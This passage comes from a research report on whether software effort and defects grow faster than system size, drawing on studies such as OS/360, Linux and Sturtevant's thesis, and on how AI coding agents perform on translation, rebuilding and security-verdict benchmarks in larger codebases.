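- **Errors in measuring size.** Regression treats the variable on the horizontal axis as exact, and random errors in it flatten the slope. Pairs of people who counted function points for the same software differed by a median of 12 percent.
- **Missing variables.** Effort also depends on such things as skill, tools and complexity. In one data set, b was 0.94 with size alone and 0.71 once the analysis included the project's length in months.
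- **Selective samples.** Organisations often leave small jobs out of their records. When Jørgensen and Kitchenham removed the quarter of the simulated projects with the least effort, the exponent fell from about 0.8 to 0.55. Removing the quarter with the most effort as well reduced it to 0.32.

The first cause probably matters less in real data than in the simulation, where the largest project was only twice the size of the smallest. Jørgensen and Kitchenham acknowledge that a wider range of sizes reduces the bias, and their correction formula gives a rough estimate of the reduction. Suppose about two-thirds of the projects are between 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical size, and measurements of size are off by 28 percent, the figure they calculated from one set of repeated counts. Correcting for the errors would raise an exponent of 0.80 only to about 0.85. Poor counting alone is therefore unlikely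 to make a real diseconomy look like a strong economy in such data.

The other two causes are harder to correct for. Project length, for example, is a doubtful control. Large projects take longer partly because of their size, so including length removes some of the effect of size itself. Staffing can also distort the results. Boehm and Valerdi mention organisations that were more productive on complex software because they gave it to their best people. If managers also put their best people on the largest projects, the records will understate how much effort size adds.

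Jørgensen and Kitchenham therefore advise against using b from such regressions as evidence of an economy or diseconomy of scale. They suggest controlled experiments that randomly assign teams to build software of different fixed sizes, although the cost of paying teams limits these to small systems. They also suggest close studies of where the effort goes in small and large projects. They could not find a good study of even the basic question of whether project management takes a larger share of the work as projects grow.

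### Small projects may gain from size while large ones lose

A power law has the same exponent at every size, but the real exponent may vary with size. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, proposed that productivity rises with size up to a certain point, which they called the most productive scale size, and falls beyond it. In eight data sets, productivity tended to rise with size among small projects and fall among large ones. As a small project grows, it can spread fixed costs over more work and make better use of specialists. Eventually the growing number of interfaces, lines of communication and documents outweighs these gains.

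A fixed amount of preparation can by itself produce a low exponent, even if every line takes the same work. Suppose every project needs two months of preparation plus one month per 1,000 lines. A 1,000-line project then takes 3 months and a 10,000-line project takes 12, four times as much, which gives a b of 0.60. A 100,000-line project takes 102 months, so b between 10,000 and 100,000 lines is 0.93. A researcher with data mostly from small projects would report an economy of scale that largely disappears in bigger ones.

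The peak was at very different sizes in different organisations, so Banker and Kemerer's result gives no general threshold above which software takes disproportionate effort. It explains how competent researchers could keep finding opposite results. In *Evidence on economies of scale in software development*, Banker, Chang and Kemerer (1994) later applied several kinds of test to 11 data sets and again found both economies and diseconomies. Dolado found no significant departures from b = 1, which is a reason for caution, though a curve that bends one way for small projects and the other way for large ones can look roughly straight overall.

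### Larger maintenance jobs can be cheaper per unit

The most direct evidence on maintenance comes from one American retailer with about 14 million lines of code. In *Project Size and Software Maintenance Productivity*, Banker and Slaughter (1994) examined 27 projects that changed the functions of 12 of its COBOL applications. They measured each project by the function points that programmers added, changed or deleted, and compared this with the hours worked.

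The most productive project covered 334 function points in 249 hours, and only two projects were larger. Banker and Slaughter concluded that about 90 percent of the projects were too small to reach the highest productivity. In their data, the 11 projects with fewer than 20 function points took 6.9 hours per point on average, while the six with more than 200 took 2.6 hours.

They offer a plausible explanation. A programmer has to understand the program before changing it, and afterwards someone has to test the system and update the documentation. Combining several requests means doing each of these tasks only once. One of the retailer's maintenance managers wanted to batch requests but said the users "wouldn't go for it".

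Banker and Slaughter used data envelopment analysis rather than fitting a power law. This method compares each project with the best performers, so a few unusually good projects can strongly affect the result. They removed several influential projects, singly and in combination, and still found an economy of scale. The result also holds, at least in direction, under Jørgensen and Kitchenham's test of reversing the regression. For the hours and function points of the 27 projects, the exponent is about 0.66 when predicting effort from size and about 0.83 when predicting size from effort. Both are below 1, although with so few projects the second could be below 1 by chance.

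The same researchers found a similar pattern at a large financial services company. In *A Field Study of Scale Economies in Software Maintenance* (1997), they estimated that combining small changes into larger planned releases could cut maintenance costs by 36 percent. They suggested that managers might reasonably forgo this saving because users would wait longer for their changes.

Both studies measure the size of the change, not the size of the system. They show that one large change can take less effort than many small ones, which would be just as true in a codebase where every change takes more effort as the codebase grows. The results conflict with COCOMO II, whose exponent usually makes the effort per changed line rise with the amount of change. The conflict is only partial, because COCOMO II can add up all the changes over a year or another period, while Banker and Slaughter looked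 at individual projects.

An agent also has to find and read the relevant code before editing it, so batching related requests might save it work in the same way. The work saved on reading and testing would have to outweigh the extra difficulty of reviewing one large change. Neither study tested whether maintenance effort grows faster than system size. A test would require comparing yearly maintenance effort across systems of different sizes, with some control for how much change their users wanted.

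### Whether larger teams are less productive

If coordination between people causes the diseconomy, productivity per person should fall as teams grow. Kelly's *Software diseconomies of scale* cites a study of open-source projects that found this. The researchers, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer of ETH Zurich, called it "a strong Ringelmann effect", the term for people becoming less productive individually as their group grows.

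Didier Sornette and colleagues, who also studied open-source projects, had argued the opposite, that output grows faster than the number of contributors because one person's work prompts others to contribute. Splitting a large project among small teams should help if Scholtes and colleagues are right, but it could remove some of the activity that makes people productive if Sornette and colleagues are.

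It is hard to decide between the two results using records of open-source work, because the number of contributors partly depends on how the project is going. People may join when a project is already busy, so a month can have many contributors and high output even if nobody makes anyone else more productive. A popular project may also attract many people who contribute once and leave, which lowers the average output per person without slowing down the regular developers. Both problems are smaller when a company assigns 20 employees to a project, so neither result applies directly to that case. Comstock and colleagues found no consensus on how project size, team size and productivity are related in software development generally.

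The case that productivity is lower in large teams is still somewhat stronger, because it fits the communication costs that Boehm and colleagues describe, and earlier studies found the same. But it supports a diseconomy of scale only to the extent that large systems need large teams. A single developer who builds a large system over many years avoids most of the coordination.

### What the exponent means for AI

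Suppose AI cuts the effort of building software to a tenth at every size, so that a falls to a tenth of its old value and b stays the same. With the same effort as before, a team can then build a system 10^(1/b) times as large. The table shows this multiple for several values of b, and the multiple if effort fell to a hundredth instead.

| b | Growth in affordable size, effort 10 times cheaper | Growth in affordable size, effort 100 times cheaper |
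|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17.8-fold | 316-fold |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 1.1 | 8.1-fold | 66-fold |
| 1.2 | 6.8-fold | 46-fold |

Even at b = 1.2, near the top of the range in the cost models, a tenfold cut in the effort needed for a project of any given size would let a team that could build 100,000 lines build about 680,000 with the same effort. The diseconomy of scale slows the growth in the size a team can build but does not cap it.

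The exponents in the table describe teams of people, and agents could change b as well as a. They could lower b by reducing communication between people, but each piece would still need to be integrated with the rest of the system.

Agents could also raise b if they save a smaller share of the effort on large systems than on small ones. Jørgensen and Kitchenham report McConnell's view that programmers write code at nearly the same rate on projects of any size, while other activities take a larger share of the effort as projects grow. If so, a tool that speeds up only the coding would save a smaller share of the total effort on a larger project.

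Such a loss of benefit could easily matter more than the whole dispute over human exponents. Suppose that the exponent b is 1.10 without AI, and that agents cut the effort of building a 10,000-line system to a tenth but that of a million-line system only to half. Before AI, the larger system took 158 times the effort of the smaller one. With AI it takes about 790 times as much, equivalent to raising b from 1.10 to 1.45.

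## Do defects and the cost of change rise as a system grows and ages?

Effort exponents describe the work of building a system. Maintainers also face the risk that a change will break something, and that years of earlier changes have made the next one harder. Most systems grow as they age, so the history of a single system rarely separates the effects of size and age. Studies that compare parts of the same system are more informative, and they link defects and slow work more closely to tangled dependencies than to the number of lines.

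### Twenty-one releases of OS/360

The classic evidence comes from OS/360, the IBM operating system that Brooks had managed. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, analysed data on 21 of its releases. The system grew by about 200 modules per release. As a stand-in for complexity, they used the share of all modules that programmers handled while preparing a release. With R for a release's place in the sequence, they fitted this curve:

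share handled = 0.14 + 0.0012 × R²

The share of modules that programmers handled rises from 14 percent at the start to 67 percent at release 21. Together with the formula for the system's size, the curve implies that programmers handled about 140 of 960 modules at the start and about 2,950 of 4,760 by release 20. The system was then five times as large, and adding roughly the same number of modules took about 22 times as much handling. Programmers handled about 11 modules a day throughout, despite changes in tools, methods and staffing, so the gaps between releases grew.

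Belady and Lehman concluded that a system loses structure over time "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". They called this the law of increasing entropy, later renamed the law of increasing complexity.

Belady and Lehman themselves called the measure behind the law "clearly inadequate". It cannot distinguish a badly organised system from an ambitious release. Adding support for a new kind of hardware, for example, might affect hundreds of modules even in a well-organised system. The data also come from one system, although a second, smaller operating system showed similar trends.

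Belady and Lehman offered a possible mechanism in a model of how faults build up. Each round of repairs leaves some old faults in place and introduces some new ones, and the next round splits each of those groups in the same way. The number of possible fault histories doubles each time, reaching 64 by the seventh stage, even if the total number of faults stays constant. A programmer then has to work out whether a fault belongs to the original design or is a side effect of an earlier repair. The doubling follows from the way the model sorts faults, and they did not count such histories in OS/360.

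The pace of growth also seems to have mattered. Three releases added clearly more than 400 modules. The first needed an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two ran late and performed disappointingly. After the last of them, the system split into at least two.

### Why Linux kept growing

If every change makes the next one harder, growth should slow down. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, expected this of Linux, which volunteers were developing with little central planning. They measured 96 versions from 1994 to January 2000 and found that growth had sped up. Their formula for the number of lines, without comments and blanks, X days after version 1.0 is

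lines = 0.21 × X² + 252 × X + 90,055

This means growth of about 250 lines a day in March 1994 and about 1,150 a day in January 2000. Extended to November 2026, the formula gives about 33 million lines, within 5 percent of the 31.4 million counted that month. The close match may be partly luck, and a match on one date does not show that growth was smooth in between.

The structure of Linux helps explain the growth. Drivers, which translate common requests into commands for particular devices, made up more than 60 percent of the code in 2000. They are largely independent of one another, so someone who adds a driver for a new network card can ignore most of the others. The five smallest subsystems, which included memory management and the main kernel code, had fewer than 10,000 lines each.

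The fast growth that Godfrey and Tu found in Linux refutes the idea that a large system must grow more slowly, but it does not show how much work each change took. Linux was attracting more developers, so its total output could rise even if each line took more work. Godfrey and Tu had no records of the hours people spent.

Lehman eventually proposed eight laws. Two of the later ones are that software must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users, and that its quality will seem to decline unless developers adapt it to changing circumstances. Israeli and Feitelson, in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, tested the laws on 810 versions of Linux released up to August 2008. They found support mainly for the laws about growth and about the stability of the development process.

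The average cyclomatic complexity of Linux's functions fell over those 14 years, mainly because developers added many small functions. Adding small functions can lower the average without making the old code any simpler. If ten functions score 12 each and a developer adds ten that score 2, the average drops to 7, but the original ten are as hard to test as before.

Evidence from other open-source projects is mixed. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), several studies found that the laws of continuing change, increasing complexity and continuing growth hold for most projects but not all. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a study of 108 fairly small projects, 17 of which became structurally simpler over time, including 11 that were growing. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025)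 found that almost all the projects it examined kept growing, but unevenly, contrary to Lehman's law of smooth growth.

The law of increasing complexity is hard to refute because it does not apply to systems whose developers work to keep complexity down. The 11 projects that grew while becoming simpler may have had such developers. If so, the clean-up still took work that measurements of the finished code do not include.

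### Defects in small and large modules

*Theory of relative defect proneness* (Koru, El Emam and colleagues, 2008) followed about 5,200 classes, the main units of code in C++, in ten programs of the KOffice suite. It counted a change as a defect fix if the programmer's note contained "bug", "fix" or "defect", which gave 10,367 fixes between 1998 and 2006. In the paper's model, the risk that a class will need a fix at any given moment is proportional to the class's size raised to a power β.

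Estimates of the exponent β ranged from 0.41 to 0.84, so a class ten times as long as another was 2.6 to 7 times as likely to need a fix. Small classes therefore had more defects per line. The exponent was below 1 with 95 percent confidence in nine of the ten programs, and with 85 percent confidence in the other.

Many earlier studies divided defects by size and plotted the result against size, which can produce a pattern even when the number of defects is unrelated to size. If every module had one defect, a 10-line module would have 100 defects per thousand lines and a 1,000-line module would have one. Koru and colleagues avoided this by relating the risk of a fix directly to size.

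Their result does not show that large systems have fewer defects per line, because a system grows mostly by gaining modules. Suppose a system has N lines divided into modules of s lines each. It has N/s modules, each with a number of defects proportional to s^β, so the total is proportional to

(N/s) × s^β = N × s^(β − 1)

If the modules stay the same length, doubling the system doubles its defects whatever the value of β. The total could more than double if the new modules interact with the old ones. Koru and colleagues' method would not detect this because it compares classes within the same program, so any risk that rises equally for all of them as the program grows cancels out.

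Taken literally, the formula also implies that a system would have the fewest defects if it were all one module. With β at 0.6, halving the length of every module would raise the number of defects by 32 percent. Koru and El Emam (2010) found that smaller modules have proportionally more coupling, which likely explains the pattern. When a programmer splits a long routine, some of its inner workings become connections between modules. Merging the modules again would hide those connections, but programmers could still get them wrong.

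Data on whole projects are scarcer. QSM, a software-estimation company, reports that defects per line fall as projects get larger. This evidence is weak because QSM's graph also plots defects divided by size against size, and testers may find a smaller share of the defects in a large system.

Coupling is a more likely cause of defects. IfSQ's *Analyzing Error-Prone System Structure* summarises a 1991 study of 450 routines. Those with the highest ratio of coupling to cohesion (how closely the contents of a routine belong together) had seven times as many errors as those with the lowest.

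### Maintenance costs at a bank

Banker, Datar and colleagues (1990), in *Software Complexity and Software Maintenance Costs*, estimated how much complexity added to the cost of maintaining software at a large American bank. They studied 65 maintenance projects on 17 COBOL applications between 1985 and 1987. The average project took about 1,000 hours. Their regression predicted a project's hours from three measures of complexity, controlling for the amount of work, the skill and experience of the staff, and several other conditions.

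The length of procedures, the blocks of code that a program can call by name, had the largest effect. Projects took the fewest hours when procedures averaged about 45 statements, and each statement above or below that average added about 15 hours to a project of average size. If an application's procedures averaged 65 statements, such a project would therefore take about 300 extra hours. Commands that jump to a distant part of the program also added about 140 hours for each percentage point increase in their share of all statements.

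Longer modules, by contrast, slightly reduced maintenance time. Each statement added to the average module saved about 0.6 hours, perhaps because a change then involved fewer modules and fewer interfaces between them. This fits the finding that small modules have more defects per line.

Banker and colleagues attributed about 30 percent of the bank's maintenance costs to high complexity. The statistical analysis is careful, but the complexity scores are averages for whole applications, so the 65 projects provide only 17 independent cases. The bank's staff considered some of the applications from the mid-1970s poorly designed and hard to maintain, and other faults in those applications could account for part of the cost attributed to complexity.

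### Tangled files in a commercial product

Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, examined eight releases of one firm's software. The C++ code in the study grew from 5.6 to 7.2 million lines. Sturtevant traced which files depended on which others, directly or through a chain of intermediate files, and sorted them into four groups:

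- core files, which depend on many others and have many that depend on them
- control files, which depend on many others but have few that depend on them
- utility files, which depend on few others but have many that depend on them
- peripheral files, which have few dependencies in either direction

The analysis covered 94,364 observations, each of one file in one release. It controlled for the file's length, age, branching and number of changes other than bug fixes. The table shows the expected number of bug fixes per release in a typical file of 550 lines.

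| Branching within the file | Peripheral | Utility | Control | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.139 | 0.200 |
| High | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.325 | 0.469 |

A core file needed 3.4 times as many fixes as a peripheral file of the same length, and a core file with high branching needed eight times as many as a peripheral file with low branching. Programmers can see branching in the file itself, but they can more easily miss a loop of dependencies, because a file can look well written and still belong to a loop that runs through thousands of others.

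Sturtevant also compared each of 178 developers' output across releases, so that differences in skill between developers would not distort the result. With a typical mix of new features and bug fixes, a developer would produce about 5,360 lines per release working only outside the core and about 3,590 working only in it, a drop of 33 percent. The thesis's headline figure is 50 percent, which is closer to its estimates for features alone (43 percent) and fixes alone (44 percent). Lines are a doubtful measure of output here, because a short change to the core may be worth more than a long one elsewhere.

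Developers who worked mostly in the core were also much more likely to leave the firm, so the firm could lose the people who understood its most difficult code. This result is based on only 17 departures. Sturtevant acknowledges that the firm may have assigned its best developers to the core, and that they may have left for better offers.

### Code quality in 39 codebases

The largest effect comes from *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), which examined 30,737 files in 39 proprietary codebases over 6 to 12 months. Tornhill worked for CodeScene, which had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the tool used to rate the files. The codebases belonged to CodeScene customers, and the paper does not disclose how the researchers selected them.

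The tool scores each file from 1 to 10 for signs of poor design, such as duplicated code and oversized classes. The share of defects in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Rating | Share of files | Defects per file | Share of all defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (8 or above) | 89.0% | 0.25 | 62% |
| Warning (4 to 8) | 9.9% | 0.94 | 26% |
| Alert (below 4) | 1.1% | 3.70 | 12% |

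Files with the worst rating had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones, and tasks involving them took 124 percent longer. Their longest tasks took about nine times as long as the longest tasks in healthy files. But the study counts defects per file and does not control for file length. If the worst files were also much longer, part of the fifteenfold difference would reflect their size.

Even if poor design caused the whole difference, bringing every alert file down to the healthy rate would remove only about 11 percent of all defects, because there were 350 such files. Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that the direction of cause is uncertain, since repeated hurried repairs can spoil a file that began in good condition. The times are less exact than they look, because they measure how long a task was marked as in progress, not hours of work, and files changed together all receive the same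 time.

### How much of the cost comes from structure

Sturtevant's thesis allows the most direct comparison between structure and size. In its model, doubling a typical file from 550 to 1,100 lines, with everything else equal, raises the expected number of fixes by only about 14 percent. Leaving out branching, so that its effect is attributed to length, raises that figure to about 27 percent. Moving a file from the periphery to the core without changing its length raises the expected number of fixes by 240 percent. Each extra year of a file's age is associated with about 6 percent fewer fixes, a small effect in the opposite direction to the one Belady and Lehman would suggest. Perhaps programmers had already found most of the faults in older files.

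These comparisons are between files. A growing system can still become more expensive to change if a larger share of its files becomes part of the core. Over the eight releases, the code grew by 29 percent and the core rose from 35 to 49 percent of all files. By Sturtevant's estimates, the core's larger share alone would raise the expected number of fixes per file by about 15 percent.

The actual number was 0.29 per file in the first release, 0.39 in the third and 0.23 in the eighth, so it did not rise steadily. The average branching score fell from 14.3 to 11.5, while the number of files with very high branching barely changed, from 440 to 439. The average therefore fell mainly because developers added simpler files, as in Linux, and these newer files may have offset the spread of the core.

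None of these studies compares whole systems of different sizes but equally good structure, so they cannot show how much of the total cost comes from size and how much from structure. Within a system, though, a file's dependencies on other files, and theirs on it, matter far more than its length. Size probably raises the cost of change mainly by giving code more chances to become entangled. Risk could therefore plausibly grow faster than size in a system whose core spreads as it grows, but this is doubtful for a system that grows mostly by adding separate parts, as Linux did with its drivers.

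## Do AI coding agents do worse in larger codebases?

AI agents do much worse on larger codebases when they have to translate or rebuild all of the code. But when they only have to find and judge one thing in the code, the strongest models do about as well in a project of nearly two million lines as in smaller ones.

### Translating and rebuilding whole projects

In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had agents translate 21 open-source projects into another programming language. The agents could read all the original code but not the tests, which ran the finished program and checked its output. They had up to four hours per project and no human help. The researchers ran two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in two agent programs each. On average, these four agents passed 91.3 percent of the tests for projects under 10,000 lines and 15.3 percent for projects of 50,000 lines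 or more.

The results for individual projects allow a finer breakdown. The table's last column counts only the best of the four agents on each project.

| Lines in the original | Projects | Average of four agents | Best agent on each project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–2,500 | 3 | 91% | 100% |
| 10,100–22,400 | 6 | 67% | 98% |
| 50,000–61,700 | 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 117,000–211,000 | 8 | 13% | 27% |

The losses on medium-sized projects were largely accidents. One agent's translation of a program that counts lines of code was off by one and failed 96 percent of its tests, while two other agents passed nearly all of them. On the large projects even the best agent usually failed, but it did no worse at 117,000 to 211,000 lines than at 50,000 to 62,000. This looks more like a sudden drop than a steady decline, and the drop comes somewhere between 22,000 and 50,000 lines, where the benchmark has no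 projects.

The large projects also differed from the small ones in other ways. One of them, a calculator, needs a symbolic mathematics engine, which no agent built. Agents had to rewrite eight of the 12 large projects in Rust, compared with three of the nine smaller ones. Size was also a poor predictor of scores among the large projects, since the best agent scored 9 percent on a 50,000-line accounting program and 51 percent on a 147,000-line data-processing tool.

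Agents also gave up early. Their runs averaged 16 to 39 minutes, although the limit was four hours. One agent wrote 773 lines to replace a 162,000-line code formatter, and agents typically implemented only 10 to 12 of a task manager's more than 52 commands. An agent that always stopped after translating about 15,000 lines' worth of functions would finish a 10,000-line project, but cover only 30 percent of a 50,000-line one and 10 percent of a 150,000-line one. Its scores would fall sharply with project size even if the code in large projects were as easy to translate as the code in small ones.

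Agents can struggle with much smaller projects than this if they have no original code to read. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tested agents on building 104 Python libraries from written specifications. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, passed 52 percent of the tests for libraries of up to 1,500 lines, but 25 percent for those above 4,000. In *RepoMod-Bench*, a 4,000-line project would have belonged to the group that agents translated almost perfectly, so there is no general size at which agents begin to fail. Early stopping was common here too. In 84.5 percent of tasks, GPT-5 never declared its work finished, often because it paused to wait for a user's reply.

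*Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest fall in performance. Thirteen models rebuilt 522 Python packages from their public interfaces and tests. Scores ranged from 0, for passing no more tests than an empty package, to 1, for matching the original. The models averaged 0.393 in the easiest of five difficulty bands and 0.038 in the hardest, a 10.3-fold difference. The bands combine module and test counts, so they do not measure lines of code directly, but packages averaged six modules in the easiest band and 119 in the hardest.

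Low spending may have limited these results. A run with the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, cost an average of $1.55 across all the packages. But raising the limit from five attempts per module to eight raised the overall score only from 0.318 to 0.344, and it also increased the cost.

### Finding and judging one thing

Scanners often report that a project uses a library with a known security flaw, and maintainers then have to work out whether the flaw can do any harm there. In many cases it cannot, for example because the project never calls the faulty function. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 75 such cases from 35 real projects. Security experts had worked out the right answers. The codebases ranged from 9,902 lines to about 4 million, with a median of 273,000.

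GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 89 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 88 percent. Accuracy overstates how well the models did, because 71 percent of the cases were harmless and an agent could score 71 percent by always answering "not affected". F1 is a stricter measure that combines the share of an agent's "affected" answers that are correct with the share of affected projects it catches. The agent that always answered "not affected" would score 0 on F1, and one that always answered "affected" would score 45 percent.

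Shi and colleagues sorted the cases by codebase size and calculated F1 for overlapping groups of 25, from about 44,000 to 1.9 million lines of code. In the largest group, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5, above their overall scores of 79.9 and 81.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.2 percent in the smallest group to 71.0 in the largest.

These figures are rough. At the benchmark's average rate, about seven of the 25 projects in each group would be affected, so missing one more could lower F1 by almost ten points. DeepSeek's overall F1 had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, as large as its apparent decline. For the two strongest models, the figures still rule out a collapse like the one in translation. The agents were less reliable at naming why a project was safe, and their scores on this varied more in large codebases.

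The amount of work explains much of the contrast with translation. A project with ten times as many lines takes roughly ten times as much translating, but it may still call a faulty library function from only two or three places. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 297,000 tokens per case. At ten tokens per line, the median codebase would be 2.7 million tokens, so the agent could have read only a small part of a typical project.

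This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The two benchmarks used different models, projects and scoring methods, and a correct yes-or-no verdict is easier to reach by luck than a working program. A direct test would give the same model both kinds of task in the same codebases.

Most maintenance, like the security task, concerns a small part of the system. But a maintainer usually has to change that part without breaking the rest, whereas the agents in *VEX-BENCH* only had to reach a verdict. No agent had to return to code it had changed before, which is a separate difficulty.

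### Whether strict scoring creates the size effect

Scoring could make agents look worse on large projects even if they were equally good at every part of the work. Suppose a task counts as solved only if the program passes every test, and an agent has a 99 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others. The agent would solve 81 percent of tasks with 21 tests, but only 38 percent of tasks with 96.

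The benchmarks do not fit this explanation. *RepoMod-Bench*, *NL2Repo-Bench* and Jin and colleagues all gave credit for each test passed, yet found that scores fell steeply as size increased. The benchmark with all-or-nothing scoring, *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), found no clear effect of size. In it, 13 models built 186 programs from written specifications. Claude Opus 5 solved 67.7 percent of the tasks completely, Claude Fable 5 solved 65.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2 percent. For each model, solved and unsolved tasks were scattered across the whole range of code sizes.

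That result is weak evidence about large codebases. Ding and colleagues looked at the size of the code that the models wrote, which depends on a model's style as well as on the task. The original projects were also small, with a median of 7,360 lines, and nine in ten had fewer than about 25,500, so an agent that fails at 100,000 lines could still do well on all of these tasks. The tasks varied in size even less than the projects did, because the task writers concentrated on important functions. Excluding the smallest and largest tenths, the projects varied about elevenfold in length and the specifications only 3.5-fold.

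Even with partial credit, a program that fails to start fails every test, and a longer program has more places for a fatal mistake. Even the best model in the study by Jin and colleagues scored zero on 41 percent of the packages, so fatal mistakes may account for part of the fall in scores. In translation, they explain less of the fall, because nearly all the large programs compiled but many lacked most of the original's functions.

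Low scores may also come from unfair tests, since a project's own tests sometimes rely on internal details that a correct rebuild need not share. Ding and colleagues suspected that *NL2Repo-Bench*, where most of the models they tried completed only about 10 percent of the tasks, had this problem, and they wrote new tests for their own benchmark. Claude Opus 5 solved two-thirds of the tasks in their benchmark, but it fully matched the original on only 5.9 percent of the packages that Jin and colleagues graded with the packages' own tests. Unfair tests would lower scores at every size, but they would cause a decline with size only if large projects had a greater share of them, which is possible but unmeasured.

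### How agents lose track of a large codebase

The simplest problem with a large codebase is that it may not fit in the context window. At ten tokens per line, the largest project in *RepoMod-Bench* would fill a million-token window twice over. But agents also fail on projects that would fit easily. In *E2E-SWE*, no run reached the million-token limit, yet even the best model failed to solve a third of the tasks. *NL2Repo-Bench* attributes Claude's lead partly to its larger window, but the models differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a 128,000-token window, scored higher than GPT-5, whose window was at least twice as large.

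In older experiments, a model was given an entire file and had one attempt at a fix. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two small models this way and found lower success with larger files. One project in the study had a file of over 125,000 lines. An agent would search such a file instead of reading all of it, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

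When a session outgrows the context window, agents commonly replace its earlier part with a summary. All the agents in *RepoMod-Bench* did this automatically. A summary might record that a module reads dates but omit that it accepts two-digit years, and the translation would then lose that feature. The benchmark does not compare runs with and without summaries, so it cannot show how much they hurt performance. Losing the history can even help at first, as it did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

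A different risk of searching is that an agent can overlook code it has no reason to look for. Reviewers sometimes point out what it missed. In one project, an agent's documentation featured one function, and a reviewer noted that people more often used another version, which was in a file outside the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked for such remarks in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 code repositories and found that 6.5 percent named existing code outside the change. The odds that a comment did so were 35 percent higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a rate of 6.5 percent to about 8.6 percent.

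People's pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar rise. People apparently also have more trouble finding relevant code in large codebases, and Farrag found no robust evidence that codebase size affects agents more. The comparison is imperfect because many of the agents' pull requests came through the accounts of developers who knew the project and could have told the agent where to look.

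After an agent finds the right code, it still has to combine what it has read. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, studied this step in seven Python projects of about 1,200 to 775,000 lines. They took tests from the projects, changed the inputs so that a model could not recall the answer, and hid the expected result. An agent that could read the code but not run it had to work out the missing value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 67 percent correct.

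Accuracy fell as agents had to combine information from more sources. With more than 20 sources, most of the five models were right less than 40 percent of the time. In one case, an agent built the correct network and listed the paths through it, but did not apply the program's two-step limit, so it included paths of three and four steps.

Accuracy also dropped once the relevant code exceeded about 600 lines, but the amount of relevant code had no significant effect after Li, Su and Lyu controlled for the number of sources. This agrees with the evidence from human maintenance that connections matter more than length. However, the number of sources accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in success even for GPT-5.2, the model with the strongest correlation.

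### Does well-structured code help agents?

If connections cause much of the difficulty, better structure should make agents more reliable. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by having models tidy up short Python programs without changing the programs' behaviour. The researchers rated the programs with the same CodeScene tool as the *Code Red* study, this time counting scores of 9 or more as healthy. Borg and Tornhill both work for CodeScene.

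Five medium-sized models each worked on 5,000 programs, and all five broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code. Qwen3-Coder, the most reliable of them, broke 19 percent of the healthy programs and 28 percent of the unhealthy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, broke 13 and 16 percent, and the same model working as an agent in Claude Code broke 4 and 5 percent. Neither of the differences for Claude was statistically significant.

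Strong models may still benefit from clean code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke healthy code 17 percent less often than unhealthy code, and Claude Code broke it 27 percent less often. Both reductions are within the range of 15 to 31 percent for the medium-sized models. The Claude runs covered only 1,000 programs and produced few failures, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. Claude Code also took fewer risks, often changing only names and formatting.

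The benefit is modest. Borg and colleagues used the health score, program length and the model's uncertainty to predict which programs a model would break, and did only slightly better than chance. The programs were solutions to programming contests, 60 to 120 lines long and independent of one another. The experiment therefore did not test tangled connections between files, which had the larger effect on human maintenance in Sturtevant's thesis.

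Structure may help on a larger scale. Jin and colleagues built a library of 1,424 reusable components, each with a defined interface, a list of dependencies, its own tests and an attached model that adapts it to the program under construction. With this library, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.525 to 0.686 in the easiest band and from 0.129 to 0.338 in the hardest, a much larger relative gain.

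Some of the components came from the projects that the agents were rebuilding. Without those components, the score in the hardest band was 0.221, still well above 0.129. The components helped only if the system adapted them. A system that inserted them unchanged scored 0.060 in that band, while a similar system with no library scored 0.135. Fitting the parts together seems to be a large part of what makes big programs hard for agents, as Brooks would have expected. But the experiment compared ways of building a program, and did not test whether agents maintain a well-structured codebase more easily than a tangled one.

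### Agents' changes to real projects

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes in which agents tried to make software faster in real projects. Maintainers accepted 64 percent of the changes in small repositories, 61 percent in medium-sized ones and 44 percent in large ones. From small to large repositories, acceptance fell from 61 to 42 percent for GitHub's Copilot, but barely changed for OpenAI's Codex (70 and 67 percent) and rose from 19 to 35 percent for Devin. However, maintainers' decisions are a poor measure of an agent's ability.

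Whether a project accepts an agent's change may depend as much on who decides as on the code. For 81 percent of the Codex changes that projects accepted, the person who launched the agent also approved the result. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that the time agents' pull requests waited for a decision varied widely between projects. About two-fifths of the variation in waiting time was between repositories, even after accounting for features such as codebase size and age. Large projects may therefore reject more of agents' work because they have stricter reviewers or different rules, even if the work is just as good.

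### Stronger models lose a smaller share

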